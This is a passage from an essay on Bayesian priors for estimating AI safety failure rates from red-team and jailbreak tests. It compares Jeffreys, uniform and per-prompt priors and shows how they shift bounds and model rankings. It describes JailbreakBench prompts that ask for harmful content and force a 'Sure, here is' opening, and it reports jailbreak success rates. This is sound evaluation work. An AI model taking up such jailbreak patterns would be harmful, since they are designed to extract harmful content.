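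Many Bayesians regard this as a serious flaw because it violates the likelihood principle, which holds that the data should affect the conclusion only through how probable each value of θ makes them. One success on the last of 100 attempts has a probability proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁹⁹ under either plan, so the conclusion should be the same. In *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples*, Berger (2024) defends the principle with an example of two scientists who watch the same 12 trials and see nine successes and three failures. One had planned 12 trials and gets a p-value of 0.073, while the other had planned to stop at the third failure and gets 0.034. Berger thinks their private plans should make no difference. Yet the prior he recommends for a single rate also gives the two scientists different results, though the difference is smaller. The estimated failure rate is 26.9% for the first scientist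 and 24.0% for the second.

Other statisticians think stopping rules ought to matter. At a forum in 1959, Peter Armitage warned that posteriors that ignore the stopping rule can mislead when an investigator deliberately stops at a favourable moment (recounted in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, 2013). In the red-team example, the Jeffreys adjustment at least moves the estimate in the right direction. If the true failure rate is 1% and many teams each stop at their first success, the average estimate is 5.5% with the ordinary Jeffreys prior and 4.1% with the stopping-rule version. Both averages are too high because some teams get lucky early and report very large rates.

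The prior also depends on how finely the grader sorts the results. With several categories, Jeffreys's rule adds half an imagined observation to each one. In Berger's example, there are three observations and about 1,000 categories. Two of the observations fall in the same category, yet the rule gives that category an estimated probability of only 0.5%. An evaluator who divided failures into ten types of harm and applied the rule to all 11 outcomes would have the same problem, because the prior would contain five imagined failures and half an imagined non-failure. After 100 tests without a failure, the estimated overall failure rate would be 5/105.5, or 4.7%, compared with 0.5% if all failures were in one category. Berger's simplest repair is to divide one imagined observation equally among the categories, which lowers the estimate to 0.9%.

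### What the prior would mean as a belief

For a fixed number of yes-or-no tests, the Jeffreys prior assigns probability (2/π) · arcsin(√θ) to a failure rate below θ. The table compares it with the uniform prior.

| Event | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate below 1% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Failure rate between 10% and 90% | 59.0% | 80.0% |
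| Failure rate above 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Failure rate above 99% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| No failures in 100 tests | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Two or fewer failures in 100 tests | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| At least 98 failures in 100 tests | 10.6% | 3.0% |

The last three rows come from the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of test results that a prior implies before any test is run. In *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) recommend using it to check a prior by asking, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?"

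The chance of a clean run is the product of each test's chance of being clean, given that all earlier tests were clean. Under the uniform prior, these chances are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product for n tests is 1/(n + 1). Under the Jeffreys prior, they are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, and their product is roughly 1/√(πn). For 1,000 tests, the chance of a clean run is 1.8% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.1% under the uniform prior.

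Published results for safety-trained models look different from either prior. Of the eleven failure rates given above for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's models, ten are below 10%, and the other is the 54.0% success rate of attacks on GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning. Eleven independent draws from the Jeffreys prior would, on average, include about two below 10% and two above 90%. The uniform prior fits worse, with about one expected at each end.

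This check is rough because developers choose what to publish, several of these rates come from the same model, and the rates measure different unwanted outcomes. But a prior for the next score in a system card would have to be very lopsided to match these rates, and both defaults are symmetric.

The obvious objection to the Jeffreys prior is that no developer expects near-total failure as much as near-total safety. A company that has spent months training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't think there is an even chance that the model will comply with most of them. Winkler and colleagues raised the same objection to symmetric priors for the contrast agent. It applies equally to the uniform prior, which also has a mean of 50%, but the problem is easier to see with the Jeffreys prior because its curve rises at both ends.

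Expecting near-total failure is less absurd for an outside evaluator than for a developer. Of the two GPT-6.2 Astra variants that SecureBio tested, one rarely refused and the other always did. Someone who didn't know which variant they had could reasonably have expected a rate near zero or one. A U-shaped prior may also suit individual prompts. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 harmful prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and nearly all the prompts showed the same refusal behaviour. That result supports expecting rates to cluster together, but not a prior with equal weight at both ends.

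### The case for a convention

Defenders of default priors can accept all of this, because they don't offer the Jeffreys prior as anyone's opinion. Robert and colleagues note that Jeffreys sometimes described priors as reflections of belief, but in his book always derived them from the probability model for the data and treated every example as if he had no prior information. José Bernardo later developed reference priors, which are also Beta(1/2, 1/2) for a single failure rate and a fixed number of tests. Gelman and colleagues describe a reference prior as a placeholder that lets the analysis go ahead with as few assumptions about the particular problem as possible.

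Berger (2004) gives the fullest defence in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*. He describes several positions, from the hope of a completely coherent objective method, which he considers unattainable, to the view that default priors are a convention for situations that call for objectivity. He thinks statisticians can often do better than a convention by finding the best way to communicate the information in the data for one well-defined kind of problem. Estimating a single rate is such a problem, and Berger (2024) calls the one-parameter Jeffreys prior "a great objective prior". He still considers subjective analysis indispensable and used it heavily in his own work when no data were available.

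Part of his argument is that most of the scientists with an informed opinion about a new drug work for the company that makes it, so regulators prefer to analyze clinical trials with methods that leave those opinions out. AI developers are in the same position as drug companies when they test their own models. If Anthropic or OpenAI used its own staff's confidence in a model as the prior, outsiders would have good reason to discount the resulting bound. A prior that everyone uses gives no developer an advantage and lets readers compare two developers' results without first comparing their opinions.

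Berger also doubts that experts are good at stating their opinions as probabilities. In a large project on fuel efficiency, he and his colleagues trained engineers to provide priors for quantities on which they had no data. Different engineers' priors almost never overlapped. His 2024 article describes astronomers who specified the error variances of their measurements from detailed knowledge of their instruments. A later analysis estimated from the data that those variances were two to four times as large as the astronomers had said. An overconfident prior for an AI model would be hard to detect after a clean run because there would be no failures to contradict it.

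Finally, Berger argues that default priors work well in repeated use. The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test result has a disease. Berger suggested giving Jeffreys priors to the three unknown rates in the calculation. In simulations, the resulting 95% intervals missed the true value about 5% of the time, and they were shorter on average than the intervals from standard methods. But the rates in the table that Berger prints range from 10% to 90%, so the table is little evidence that the method works for a failure rate of 0.1%. In a rejoinder to his critics, Berger (2006) says that no default prior is automatically well calibrated, and that statisticians have to establish good calibration for each kind of problem but can then reuse the solution.

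### The subjectivist answer

Joseph Kadane, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?* (2006) that objective Bayesian analysis is none of the three. He says it isn't objective, because Berger concedes that the choice of model is subjective, and it isn't Bayesian, because it violates the likelihood principle. He thinks it unwise because an analyst who calls a prior objective is trying to get readers' consent without an argument, while one who admits to a personal prior has to persuade them that it is reasonable.

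His objection is strongest when someone interprets the posterior. After 100 clean tests, the Jeffreys prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1.90%. For a subjectivist, a probability is somebody's degree of belief, and that person should be willing to bet on it. Before any testing, the Jeffreys prior gives even odds that the model fails more than half the time. A developer who would refuse a bet at those odds has no reason to accept bets based on the posterior, because the posterior is someone's belief only if the prior was.

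In a rejoinder quoted in *Irony and Bad Faith* (2012), Berger complains that many self-described subjectivists use convenient "weakly informative" priors that give ridiculous answers, then deflect objections by calling the priors "subjective". He adds, provocatively, that "the only true subjectivists are the objective Bayesians". This is a fair criticism of careless practice, but it doesn't answer Kadane, who wants analysts to work harder on their priors and defend them in public.

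The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Berger accepts that no statistical analysis is objective in a philosophical sense and keeps the word "objective" partly because it carries weight with people outside statistics. *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues, 2018), a sympathetic review of the field, acknowledges that the field's names for such priors are sometimes misleading. Draper, in *Coherence and calibration*, takes a middle position in the same exchange as Kadane. He considers all Bayesian work subjective but thinks diffuse priors sometimes help an analyst give well-calibrated answers, depending on how past observations relate to future ones.

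For a published safety score, Berger has the better case. Readers want to know how much the tests show, and they can recompute a bound from a standard prior if the developer publishes n, x and the stopping rule. Kadane's argument is stronger when someone has to decide whether to release a model. If a company requires a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 2%, then 100 tests without a failure meet this requirement under the Jeffreys prior but not under the uniform prior. Whoever approves the release acts on this probability and should be prepared to defend it as a judgment about that model.

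Berger recommends running the analysis with a default prior as well as the subjective one. If the answers differ, the analyst checks whether the difference comes from something the expert believes or from a feature of the curve that nobody thought about. That check would have caught the parameter a, whose value nobody had chosen, in Winkler and colleagues' prior for the contrast agent.

### When the unbelievable half of the prior matters

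Gelman and colleagues see little use in dividing priors into subjective and objective. They judge a prior by the information it contains and by how that information affects the results under a particular probability model and data set. One of their examples is close to a safety test. With 40 successes in 75 trials, almost any reasonable prior will do, but with 75 successes in 75 trials, they warn that the analyst has to choose the prior very carefully. If the successes are refusals, the second result has no failures, and the estimated failure rate is 1.3% (1/77) under the uniform prior and 0.66% (0.5/76) under the Jeffreys prior.

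Gelman and colleagues point out that the theory behind reference priors relies on approximations that hold when the data contain a strong signal. Because a clean run contains no failures, the failure rate estimated with a uniform prior stays at about twice the Jeffreys estimate, however long the run continues. This weakens the claim that a default prior lets the data dominate.

Their main example shows how misleading a uniform prior can be when the true effect is small. A study of about 3,000 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. A uniform prior on the difference gives a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have daughters. But known differences in the sex ratio between groups are usually half a point or less. With a prior that treats differences of up to about a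 point as plausible, the estimate falls from 8 points to 0.2. The seemingly neutral uniform prior gave very large differences as much weight as small ones, and data from 3,000 people were not enough to correct for that.

The implausible part of a default prior matters much less once a safety test has enough clean results. Suppose an evaluator is certain before testing that a model fails less than 10% of the time, and so cuts off the Jeffreys prior at 10%. This removes about 80% of the prior's probability, including all the rates that critics find absurd. After 100 tests with no failures, the upper bound is 1.90% with or without the cut, because the uncut posterior gives a probability of only about 0.0004% to a failure rate above 10%.

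Critics are therefore right that nobody expects near-total failure, but this has little practical effect on this bound. The bound depends mainly on how the prior distributes probability among rates below a few percent, which are too low to tell apart with 100 tests. A developer who objects to the Jeffreys prior needs an argument about whether a failure rate of 0.01% is more plausible than one of 1%. With very few tests, the prior's upper range matters too. After five tests without a failure, a uniform prior still leaves a 53% probability that the failure rate is above 10%.

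The upper range also matters when an evaluator asks whether the failure rate is exactly zero. The standard Bayesian approach compares the probability of the data under two hypotheses, and the ratio is called the Bayes factor. If the rate is exactly zero, 100 clean tests are certain. If the rate is unknown, their probability is 1.0% under the uniform prior and 5.6% under the Jeffreys prior, so the Bayes factors in favour of a zero rate are 101 and 18. With the Jeffreys prior cut off at 10%, the factor is only 3.6, even though the cut-off made no difference to the upper bound. The full priors produce larger factors because they give more probability to high failure rates, which make 100 clean tests very unlikely.

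Berger gives a similar warning about an experiment on psychokinesis, in which people tried to influence a random device by thought. In about 104 million trials, the share of one outcome differed from 50% by about 0.018 percentage points. With even prior odds and a uniform prior on the size of any effect, the posterior probability of no effect was 92%. With the narrow prior most favourable to an effect, that probability was 0.6%. Berger, who usually defends default priors, calls the uniform prior "not really reasonable" here because people would have noticed a large psychokinetic effect long ago. Gelman and colleagues go further, saying that anyone who compares hypotheses this way must be willing to defend every detail of the prior. When the hypothesis is that a model never fails, those details include the prior probability that it fails almost every time.

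## What changes when every prompt gets its own prior?

A safety-trained model probably won't fail on nearly every prompt, but it may fail nearly every time on a particular one. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Blackbox LLM Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues gave each prompt in a jailbreak benchmark its own Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), because they weakly expected the model either to refuse a given prompt almost always or to answer it almost always. That is a sensible belief about a single prompt, but it causes problems when an evaluator combines a hundred such priors to get an overall failure rate.

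The per-prompt rate, θᵢ, is the probability that the model fails when someone sends it prompt i. The benchmark-wide rate is the average of θᵢ over all M prompts. If the benchmark-wide rate is 2%, the model might fail 2% of the time on every prompt, or it might fail every time on two prompts in 100 and never on the rest. In the first case, someone who wants an answer to one particular prompt and tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting it (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). In the second case, retrying doesn't help, because the model either answers that prompt on the first try or never answers it.

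### Fifty samples of each prompt

Longjohn and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Each prompt asked for harmful content, such as a defamatory article, and told the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". The model refused 98 of them under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. The researchers then switched to random sampling and collected 50 responses to each prompt. They counted replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase as refusals and checked the rest by hand.

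The researchers used the posteriors for the 100 prompts to estimate how many had a true refusal rate above 95%. The most probable number was 94.

Some of the drop from 98 to 94 comes from the prior and the limited number of samples. Suppose the samples had matched the greedy run, with 98 prompts refused 50 times out of 50 and two never refused. Under the Jeffreys prior, each of the 98 would have a 97.7% probability of a refusal rate above 95%, and the most probable number of prompts above 95% would be 96. But 98 would still have a probability of about 10%, whereas in the revised version of the study its probability is below one in 100 million. The samples therefore give good reason to reject 98, whatever one thinks of the prior.

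The average refusal rate is a different matter. The revised version also reports that the greedy score lies outside the 95% credible interval for the average, and treats the greedy score as optimistic. In the hypothetical case of perfect agreement, the estimated average failure rate would be

(98 × 0.5 + 2 × 50.5)/(100 × 51) = 2.94%

with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.2%. That interval excludes the observed 2% even though no sample contradicts it. The real samples did contain extra failures, so the greedy score may well be optimistic, but its position outside the interval is weak evidence for this.

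The repeated samples are most useful for assessing the worst prompt. The researchers put a 90% probability on at least one harmful prompt having a refusal rate below 2%, which would let an attacker who resends it succeed almost every time. A single greedy run shows that two prompts can fail but not how often they do.

Longjohn and colleagues chose the uniform prior for a second experiment, in which a language model judge chose between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano on each of 80 prompts. They had little idea which model the judge would favour on any prompt, and no reason to expect its preferences to be all-or-nothing. In one run, the judge favoured GPT-4o mini on 41 prompts, but repeated sampling found only about 23 on which it would choose that model more than 75% of the time.

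The workshop version describes both experiments as preliminary. The revision adds two benchmarks of agent tasks and keeps the priors for the original two experiments. But when it compares methods for deciding which prompt to sample next, it uses the Jeffreys prior on all four benchmarks, as a convention that starts the methods equal rather than as a belief about refusals.

### A fixed list of prompts, or a sample of possible prompts

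Suppose an evaluator samples ten responses to each of 100 prompts and sees no failures. Whether this counts as 1,000 tests depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

The target could be the average failure rate on exactly these 100 prompts. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat a benchmark's questions as a finite population in this way and look for tight confidence intervals on a model's accuracy from a limited number of queries. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, an evaluator who asks every question knows the rate exactly, so the standard-error formula's margin of zero for a perfect score is correct.

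With random sampling, some uncertainty remains, but 1,000 clean samples are as informative about this average as 1,000 tests with one common failure rate. If the rates differ between prompts, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − θ₁)¹⁰ × (1 − θ₂)¹⁰ × … × (1 − θ₁₀₀)¹⁰

For a given average failure rate, a clean run is most likely when every prompt has the same rate. The exact 95% upper bound of 0.30% from 1,000 clean tests therefore holds for the average rate across the 100 prompts, however unevenly the failures are spread.

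Most readers of a safety score care more about prompts outside the benchmark than those in it. For them, the 100 prompts are a sample from a much larger set. If a model refuses a prompt once, it will probably refuse it again, so a second refusal adds little information about other prompts.

The size of this effect depends on how much the rates vary. Let μ be the average failure rate over all possible prompts and V the variance of the per-prompt rates. Two samples of the same randomly chosen prompt have the correlation

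ρ = V/(μ(1 − μ))

With n samples of each of M prompts, the variance of the observed failure share is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for Mn independent tests. The effective number of tests is therefore

Mn/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If all prompts have the same failure rate, ρ is 0 and the 1,000 samples are equivalent to 1,000 independent tests. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, ρ is 1 and the samples are equivalent to only 100 tests, because nine of the ten samples from each prompt add no information. With ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 182.

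A run with no failures is correspondingly weaker evidence. A model with a 1% failure rate on every prompt would have a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 samples. If the rates instead vary between prompts according to a Beta(0.01, 0.99) distribution, which has the same mean and ρ = 0.5, the model has a 5.3% chance of passing ten samples of each of 100 prompts. The evaluator could just about rule out a 1% failure rate on new prompts, but not one of 0.3%.

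Some evidence suggests that per-prompt rates do vary this much. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that success rates on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, were bimodal, meaning that models tended to solve a given task either always or never. A beta-binomial model, which allows the rate to vary more than a binomial model does, fitted the data better. GAIA measures capability, not safety, but refusals on JailbreakBench look similar, with models refusing most prompts almost every time and a few hardly ever.

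An evaluator who wants a cautious figure for new prompts can count each prompt as one test, which fails if any of its samples fail. This avoids treating repeated samples of one prompt as independent tests. If none of 100 prompts fails, the upper bounds are the familiar 2.9% under the uniform prior and 1.9% under the Jeffreys prior. The method assumes that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, and it discards what the repeated samples show about rare failures.

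### How separate priors add up

Giving every prompt its own prior looks more careful than pooling all the samples, since it allows the rates to differ. But independent priors also amount to a strong claim about their average. A Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution has a mean of 50% and a variance of

(1/2 × 1/2)/(1² × 2) = 0.125

which is a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Averaging 100 independent rates divides the standard deviation by √100, so the benchmark-wide rate has a prior mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Before any testing, the evaluator is practically certain that the model fails between 40% and 60% of the time. A benchmark-wide rate of 10%, high for a current model, is more than eleven standard deviations away. Nobody chose this prior, and hardly anyone who wrote it down directly would accept it.

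Giving every prompt its own Jeffreys prior can greatly raise the estimated failure rate. If 100 prompts are each sampled ten times without a failure, each prompt's posterior is Beta(0.5, 10.5), with a mean failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Since every prompt has the same posterior, the benchmark-wide estimate is also 4.5%. Pooling the 1,000 samples under one Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/1,001, or 0.05%. The first estimate is 91 times higher because the 100 separate priors add 50 imagined failures in total, while the pooled prior adds half of one.

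This gets worse as an evaluator spreads a fixed number of samples over more prompts. The table shows the estimated benchmark-wide failure rate after 1,000 samples with no failures, using a separate prior for each prompt.

| Prompts | Clean samples of each | Jeffreys priors | Uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.50% | 0.98% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25% | 33% |

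The last row is the best evidence of the four about how the model treats new prompts, because it covers the most prompts. But it also produces the least plausible estimate, since an evaluator who sends 1,000 different harmful prompts and sees the model refuse them all would report a failure rate of 25%.

Adding prompts does not help. With x failures in total and n samples of each of M prompts, a separate Beta(a, b) prior for each prompt gives an average of

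(x/M + a)/(n + a + b)

After a clean run, x is 0 and M disappears from the formula, so even 10,000 prompts with ten clean samples each would give an estimate of 4.5%. Adding prompts only narrows the interval around that wrong estimate. For 100 prompts with ten clean samples each, the 95% credible interval for the benchmark-wide rate runs from about 3.4% to 5.8%. Even if the true average on those prompts were at the lower end, 3.4%, the chance of a clean run would be at most 0.966¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, so the data contradict the whole interval.

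*Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) describes the same failure in a simpler setting. Each of many unknown quantities is measured once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and has a flat prior. The posterior for any single quantity is reasonable. But as the number of quantities grows, the posterior for the average of their squares concentrates sharply around the true average plus 2.

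Reference prior theory also explains why separate Jeffreys priors seem reasonable. When the data divide into independent parts, each with its own unknown rate, the product of the separate Jeffreys priors is the reference prior for each rate. But it may be a poor prior for quantities calculated from those rates, such as their average. An evaluator can therefore defend using it for per-prompt results even if it is unsuitable for the headline score.

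*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also gives each benchmark item its own prior, using a Dirichlet, which extends the Beta prior to more than two outcomes. It recommends reporting posterior means with credible intervals, and shows that under a uniform prior the posterior mean ranks models in the same order as their plain average accuracy. The order stays the same because every model's average goes through the same formula, but the averages themselves change. With ten samples per prompt, observed failure rates of 0% and 1% become 8.3% and 9.2%. This change matters much less on a hard mathematics benchmark, where models often fail, than on a safety test.

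### Counting the prompts that a model reliably refuses

An evaluator can avoid the average and count how many prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time, as Longjohn and colleagues did. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the count is also very sensitive to the prior. If all ten samples of a prompt are refusals, the uniform prior makes the probability of a refusal rate above 95%

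1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%

Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that the model reliably refuses a given prompt is 69%. Across 100 such prompts, the expected number it reliably refuses is 69 under the Jeffreys prior and 43 under the other default, with a standard deviation of about five in each case. Neither posterior leaves any realistic chance that the model reliably refuses all 100, even though it has not failed once in 1,000 samples.

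The next table gives the same probability for other numbers of clean samples. It includes two priors that lie closer to Haldane's.

| Prior for one prompt | 2 clean samples | 10 clean samples | 50 clean samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 14% | 43% | 93% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 37% | 69% | 98% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 82% | 94% | 99.7% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 98% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

With two samples, the answer comes almost entirely from the prior. The revised study found the same on real data when its researchers reran the analysis under five priors from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). With two samples per prompt, taken in turn, the average error in the estimated count differed between priors by up to 65 prompts out of 100 on JailbreakBench, but by fewer than 10 out of 80 on the preference benchmark, where most rates are less extreme. With five samples per prompt, the difference on JailbreakBench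 was still as large as 60 prompts.

Even with 50 samples per prompt, the choice of prior could have changed the main result. Under a uniform prior, a prompt refused 50 times out of 50 has a 93% probability of clearing the threshold. A model that refused all 5,000 requests would therefore have an expected 92.7 prompts clearing the threshold, fewer than the 94 that Longjohn and colleagues found for a model that had some failures.

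An evaluator can remedy this by taking more samples or lowering the threshold. To be 95% sure that one prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, the evaluator needs 58 samples under the uniform prior or 38 under the Jeffreys prior, all of them refusals. For 100 prompts, that means 5,800 or 3,800 responses. If the threshold is lowered to 80%, ten refusals in ten samples give a 91% probability under the uniform prior that the prompt's refusal rate is above it.

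The worst prompt's failure rate is even harder to estimate. If 100 prompts are each sampled ten times with no failures, the posterior median for the highest failure rate among them is about 30% under separate Jeffreys priors and 36% under uniform ones. A prompt with a failure rate that high could still produce ten refusals by luck, and the independent priors make it likely that at least one of the 100 has such a rate. On JailbreakBench, the estimate for the worst prompt was based on observed failures, but after a run with no failures it would depend mostly on the prior.

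### Shrinking the imagined counts

One fix is to shrink each prompt's imagined counts as the number of prompts grows. Berger and colleagues take this approach for results that fall into many categories, dividing one imagined observation equally among them. They arrived at it by looking for a single prior that would work well for all the categories at once. They say they know of no problem with several unknowns in which they would recommend Jeffreys's rule.

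For any single category, the reference posterior after n observations is Beta(xᵢ + 1/2, n − xᵢ + 1/2), where xᵢ is the number of observations in that category. When there are more than two categories, no Dirichlet prior that adds the same count a to every category can match all of these posteriors. Berger and colleagues therefore looked for the a that brought the posteriors closest to the reference posteriors, averaging the distance over the data that the reference prior predicts. With m categories, the best a was about 0.8/m for every sample size they tried, from 5 to 500, and for m from 10 to 1,000. They recommend rounding it to 1/m.

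The result extends to prompts only by analogy, because category probabilities must sum to one and the failure rates of different prompts need not. But the arithmetic still works. With 100 prompts, each gets a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior, and together the priors contain one imagined failure. After ten clean samples of each prompt, the estimated benchmark-wide rate is 0.01/10.02, or 0.10%, the same as pooling the 1,000 samples under one uniform prior. With 1,000 prompts and one clean sample of each, the priors shrink to Beta(0.001, 0.001) and the estimate is again 0.10%, compared with 25% under separate Jeffreys priors.

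The shrunken prior corrects the average by making the evaluator nearly certain about each prompt almost immediately. After a single refusal, a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives a 97% probability that the prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, which one response cannot justify. Kerman objects to priors close to Haldane's for this reason, and the objection now applies to every per-prompt result.

The conclusion about one prompt also depends on how many others are in the benchmark. In a benchmark of ten prompts, the prior for each would be Beta(0.1, 0.1), and one refusal would give a probability of 75%. If the evaluator adds 90 prompts but hasn't run any of them yet, the same refusal gives 97%, even though there is no new evidence about the first prompt.

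Shrinking the numbers of imagined failures and successes doesn't make the prior believable either. The benchmark-wide rate still has a prior mean of 50%, now with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, because under this prior about half the prompts fail nearly always and the other half nearly never. The data quickly outweigh the prior, but an evaluator who ran a prior predictive check would reject it. Shrinking only the imagined failures, for example with a Beta(0.01, 1) prior for each prompt, lowers the prior mean to about 1%. But an evaluator who does this is no longer using a default prior, and is claiming to know that failures are rare.

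Berger and colleagues also suggest giving *a* its own prior and letting the data help set it, which makes the analysis a hierarchical model. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) describes their approaches as promising for many more models. In an example from Berger and colleagues, three observations fall in two of 1,000 categories, and the value of *a* best supported by the data alone is near 1.4/m, close to the simple rule. But when every observation falls in the same category, as in a safety test with no failures, the most probable value of *a* is zero, which they say an analyst cannot use.

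## Can a default prior change which model ranks as safer?

People who compare safety scores often care more about how the models rank than about their exact failure rates. If two models take the same number of independent tests and share a prior, the choice of prior can't reverse their ranking. The ranking can reverse if the models took different numbers of tests, if they have different priors, or if the score isn't a simple average.

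### Why equal test counts preserve the order

Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior changes the gaps between models on the medical benchmark *HealMed* (2026), but not their order. *HealMed* put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and counted explicit refusals, which are the failures here. Each model gave 3,600 responses. The published rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4, 0.03% for o4-mini and zero for Gemini 3 Flash correspond to 16, 2, 1 and 0 refusals. In the same order, the posterior means are 0.47%, 0.08%, 0.06% and 0.03% under the uniform prior, and 0.46%, 0.07%, 0.04% and 0.01% under the Jeffreys prior.

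Suppose model A fails x of n tests and model B fails y of n, with y greater than x. Under a shared Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean failure rates are (x + a)/(n + a + b) for A and (y + a)/(n + a + b) for B. The denominators are equal, so B has the higher mean for any a and b.

For the quantiles, divide B's posterior density by A's. Apart from a constant, the ratio is

θᵃ⁺ʸ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ʸ⁻¹ / θᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹ = (θ/(1 − θ))ʸ⁻ˣ

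The ratio of B's density to A's rises with the failure rate θ. Both densities have a total area of 1, so B's density must start below A's, cross it once and stay above it. B therefore has less probability than A below any given failure rate, so every quantile of B, including the median and the upper 95% bound, is higher than A's.

Statisticians call this relation stochastic dominance. *Convex transform order of Beta distributions with some consequences* (2020) treats the conditions for it among Beta distributions as known results. The shared prior cancels out of the ratio, so the proof holds for any prior that allows a range of rates, including an informed one.

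The proof also needs n to be the same for both models. Extra tests give a posterior more weight, which has no fixed effect on the order. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) similarly proves that, for beta-binomial distributions, raising the mean parameter always shifts the distribution upwards, but raising the weight parameter can shift it either way, depending on the other parameters.

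### No failures in 50 against one in 400

Suppose model A has no failures in 50 tests and model B has one in 400. The observed failure rates are 0% and 0.25%, so A looks safer. Under the uniform prior, the posterior means are 1/52 (about 1.9%) for A and 2/402 (about 0.5%) for B, so B looks safer. The table adds three other priors, including Kerman's neutral prior and a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior with a mean of 1%.

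| Prior | Mean, A | Mean, B | Upper 95% bound, A | Upper 95% bound, B | Probability that A is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1.92% | 0.50% | 5.70% | 1.18% | 21% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.98% | 0.37% | 3.75% | 0.97% | 42% |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.66% | 0.33% | 2.90% | 0.90% | 54% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.17% | 0.27% | 0.97% | 0.78% | 82% |

The ranking depends on the posterior summary as well as the prior. Under the neutral prior, B has the lower mean failure rate, but A is slightly more likely to be the safer model. A's posterior puts most of its probability on very low rates, but a long tail of high rates pulls up its mean. B ranks as safer by the upper bound under all four priors. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) mentions ranking models by a lower credible bound on accuracy as a conservative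 option. The equivalent for failure rates is to rank by the upper bound.

A simple rule predicts when the means reverse. If the prior's imagined counts are small compared with the real ones, B has the lower mean when

n_B/n_A > (x_B + a)/(x_A + a)

With no failures for A and one for B, the right-hand side is (1 + a)/a. For the order to reverse, B's test therefore has to be more than twice as long as A's under the uniform prior, three times under the Jeffreys prior, four times under the neutral prior and about 11 times when a is 0.1. In the example, B's test is eight times as long. Under the Haldane prior, the order never reverses.

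The Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior puts A ahead because it adds only 0.1 imagined failures, not because of its 1% mean, which looks like an informed judgment that failures are rare. A Beta(1, 99) prior has the same mean but adds one imagined failure, and it puts B ahead, at 0.40% to A's 0.67%. The number of imagined failures also made the difference with Winkler and colleagues' prior for the contrast agent.

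The reversal may be a distortion, or it may be a proper allowance for A's short test. A's 50 passes in 50 tests are weak evidence that it is safer than B, so the raw share is a poor reason to rank A first. A model with a true failure rate of 0.25%, the same as B's observed share, would pass 50 tests in a row 88% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1% would do so 61% of the time.

Ranking models by raw shares also gives developers an incentive to run as few tests as possible. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of a perfect score on 50 tests but only a 13% chance on 400. The default priors remove much of that incentive.

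However, the size of the correction is arbitrary. The uniform prior makes A's estimated failure rate almost four times B's, and A's 1.92% comes entirely from the imagined failure that the prior adds. Someone who believes the prior and has to pick a model today should use the posterior mean, since it equals the probability that the next test fails. Anyone else should conclude that A needs more testing. A's mean would fall below B's after 200 clean tests in total under the uniform prior, or 133 under the Jeffreys prior. Running 350 more tests on A would give both models the same number of tests, and the ranking would then be the same under any shared prior.

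### Where unequal counts come from

Evaluators seldom plan to give models different numbers of tests. But in factuality tests, the number of scored answers differs between models when they decline some questions and the evaluator scores only the ones they attempt.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reprints results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table below shows them recomputed with wrong answers counted as failures. The counts come from rounded percentages, so they may be off by a few.

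| Model | Questions attempted | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of attempted | Share of attempted, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3,928 | 48.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
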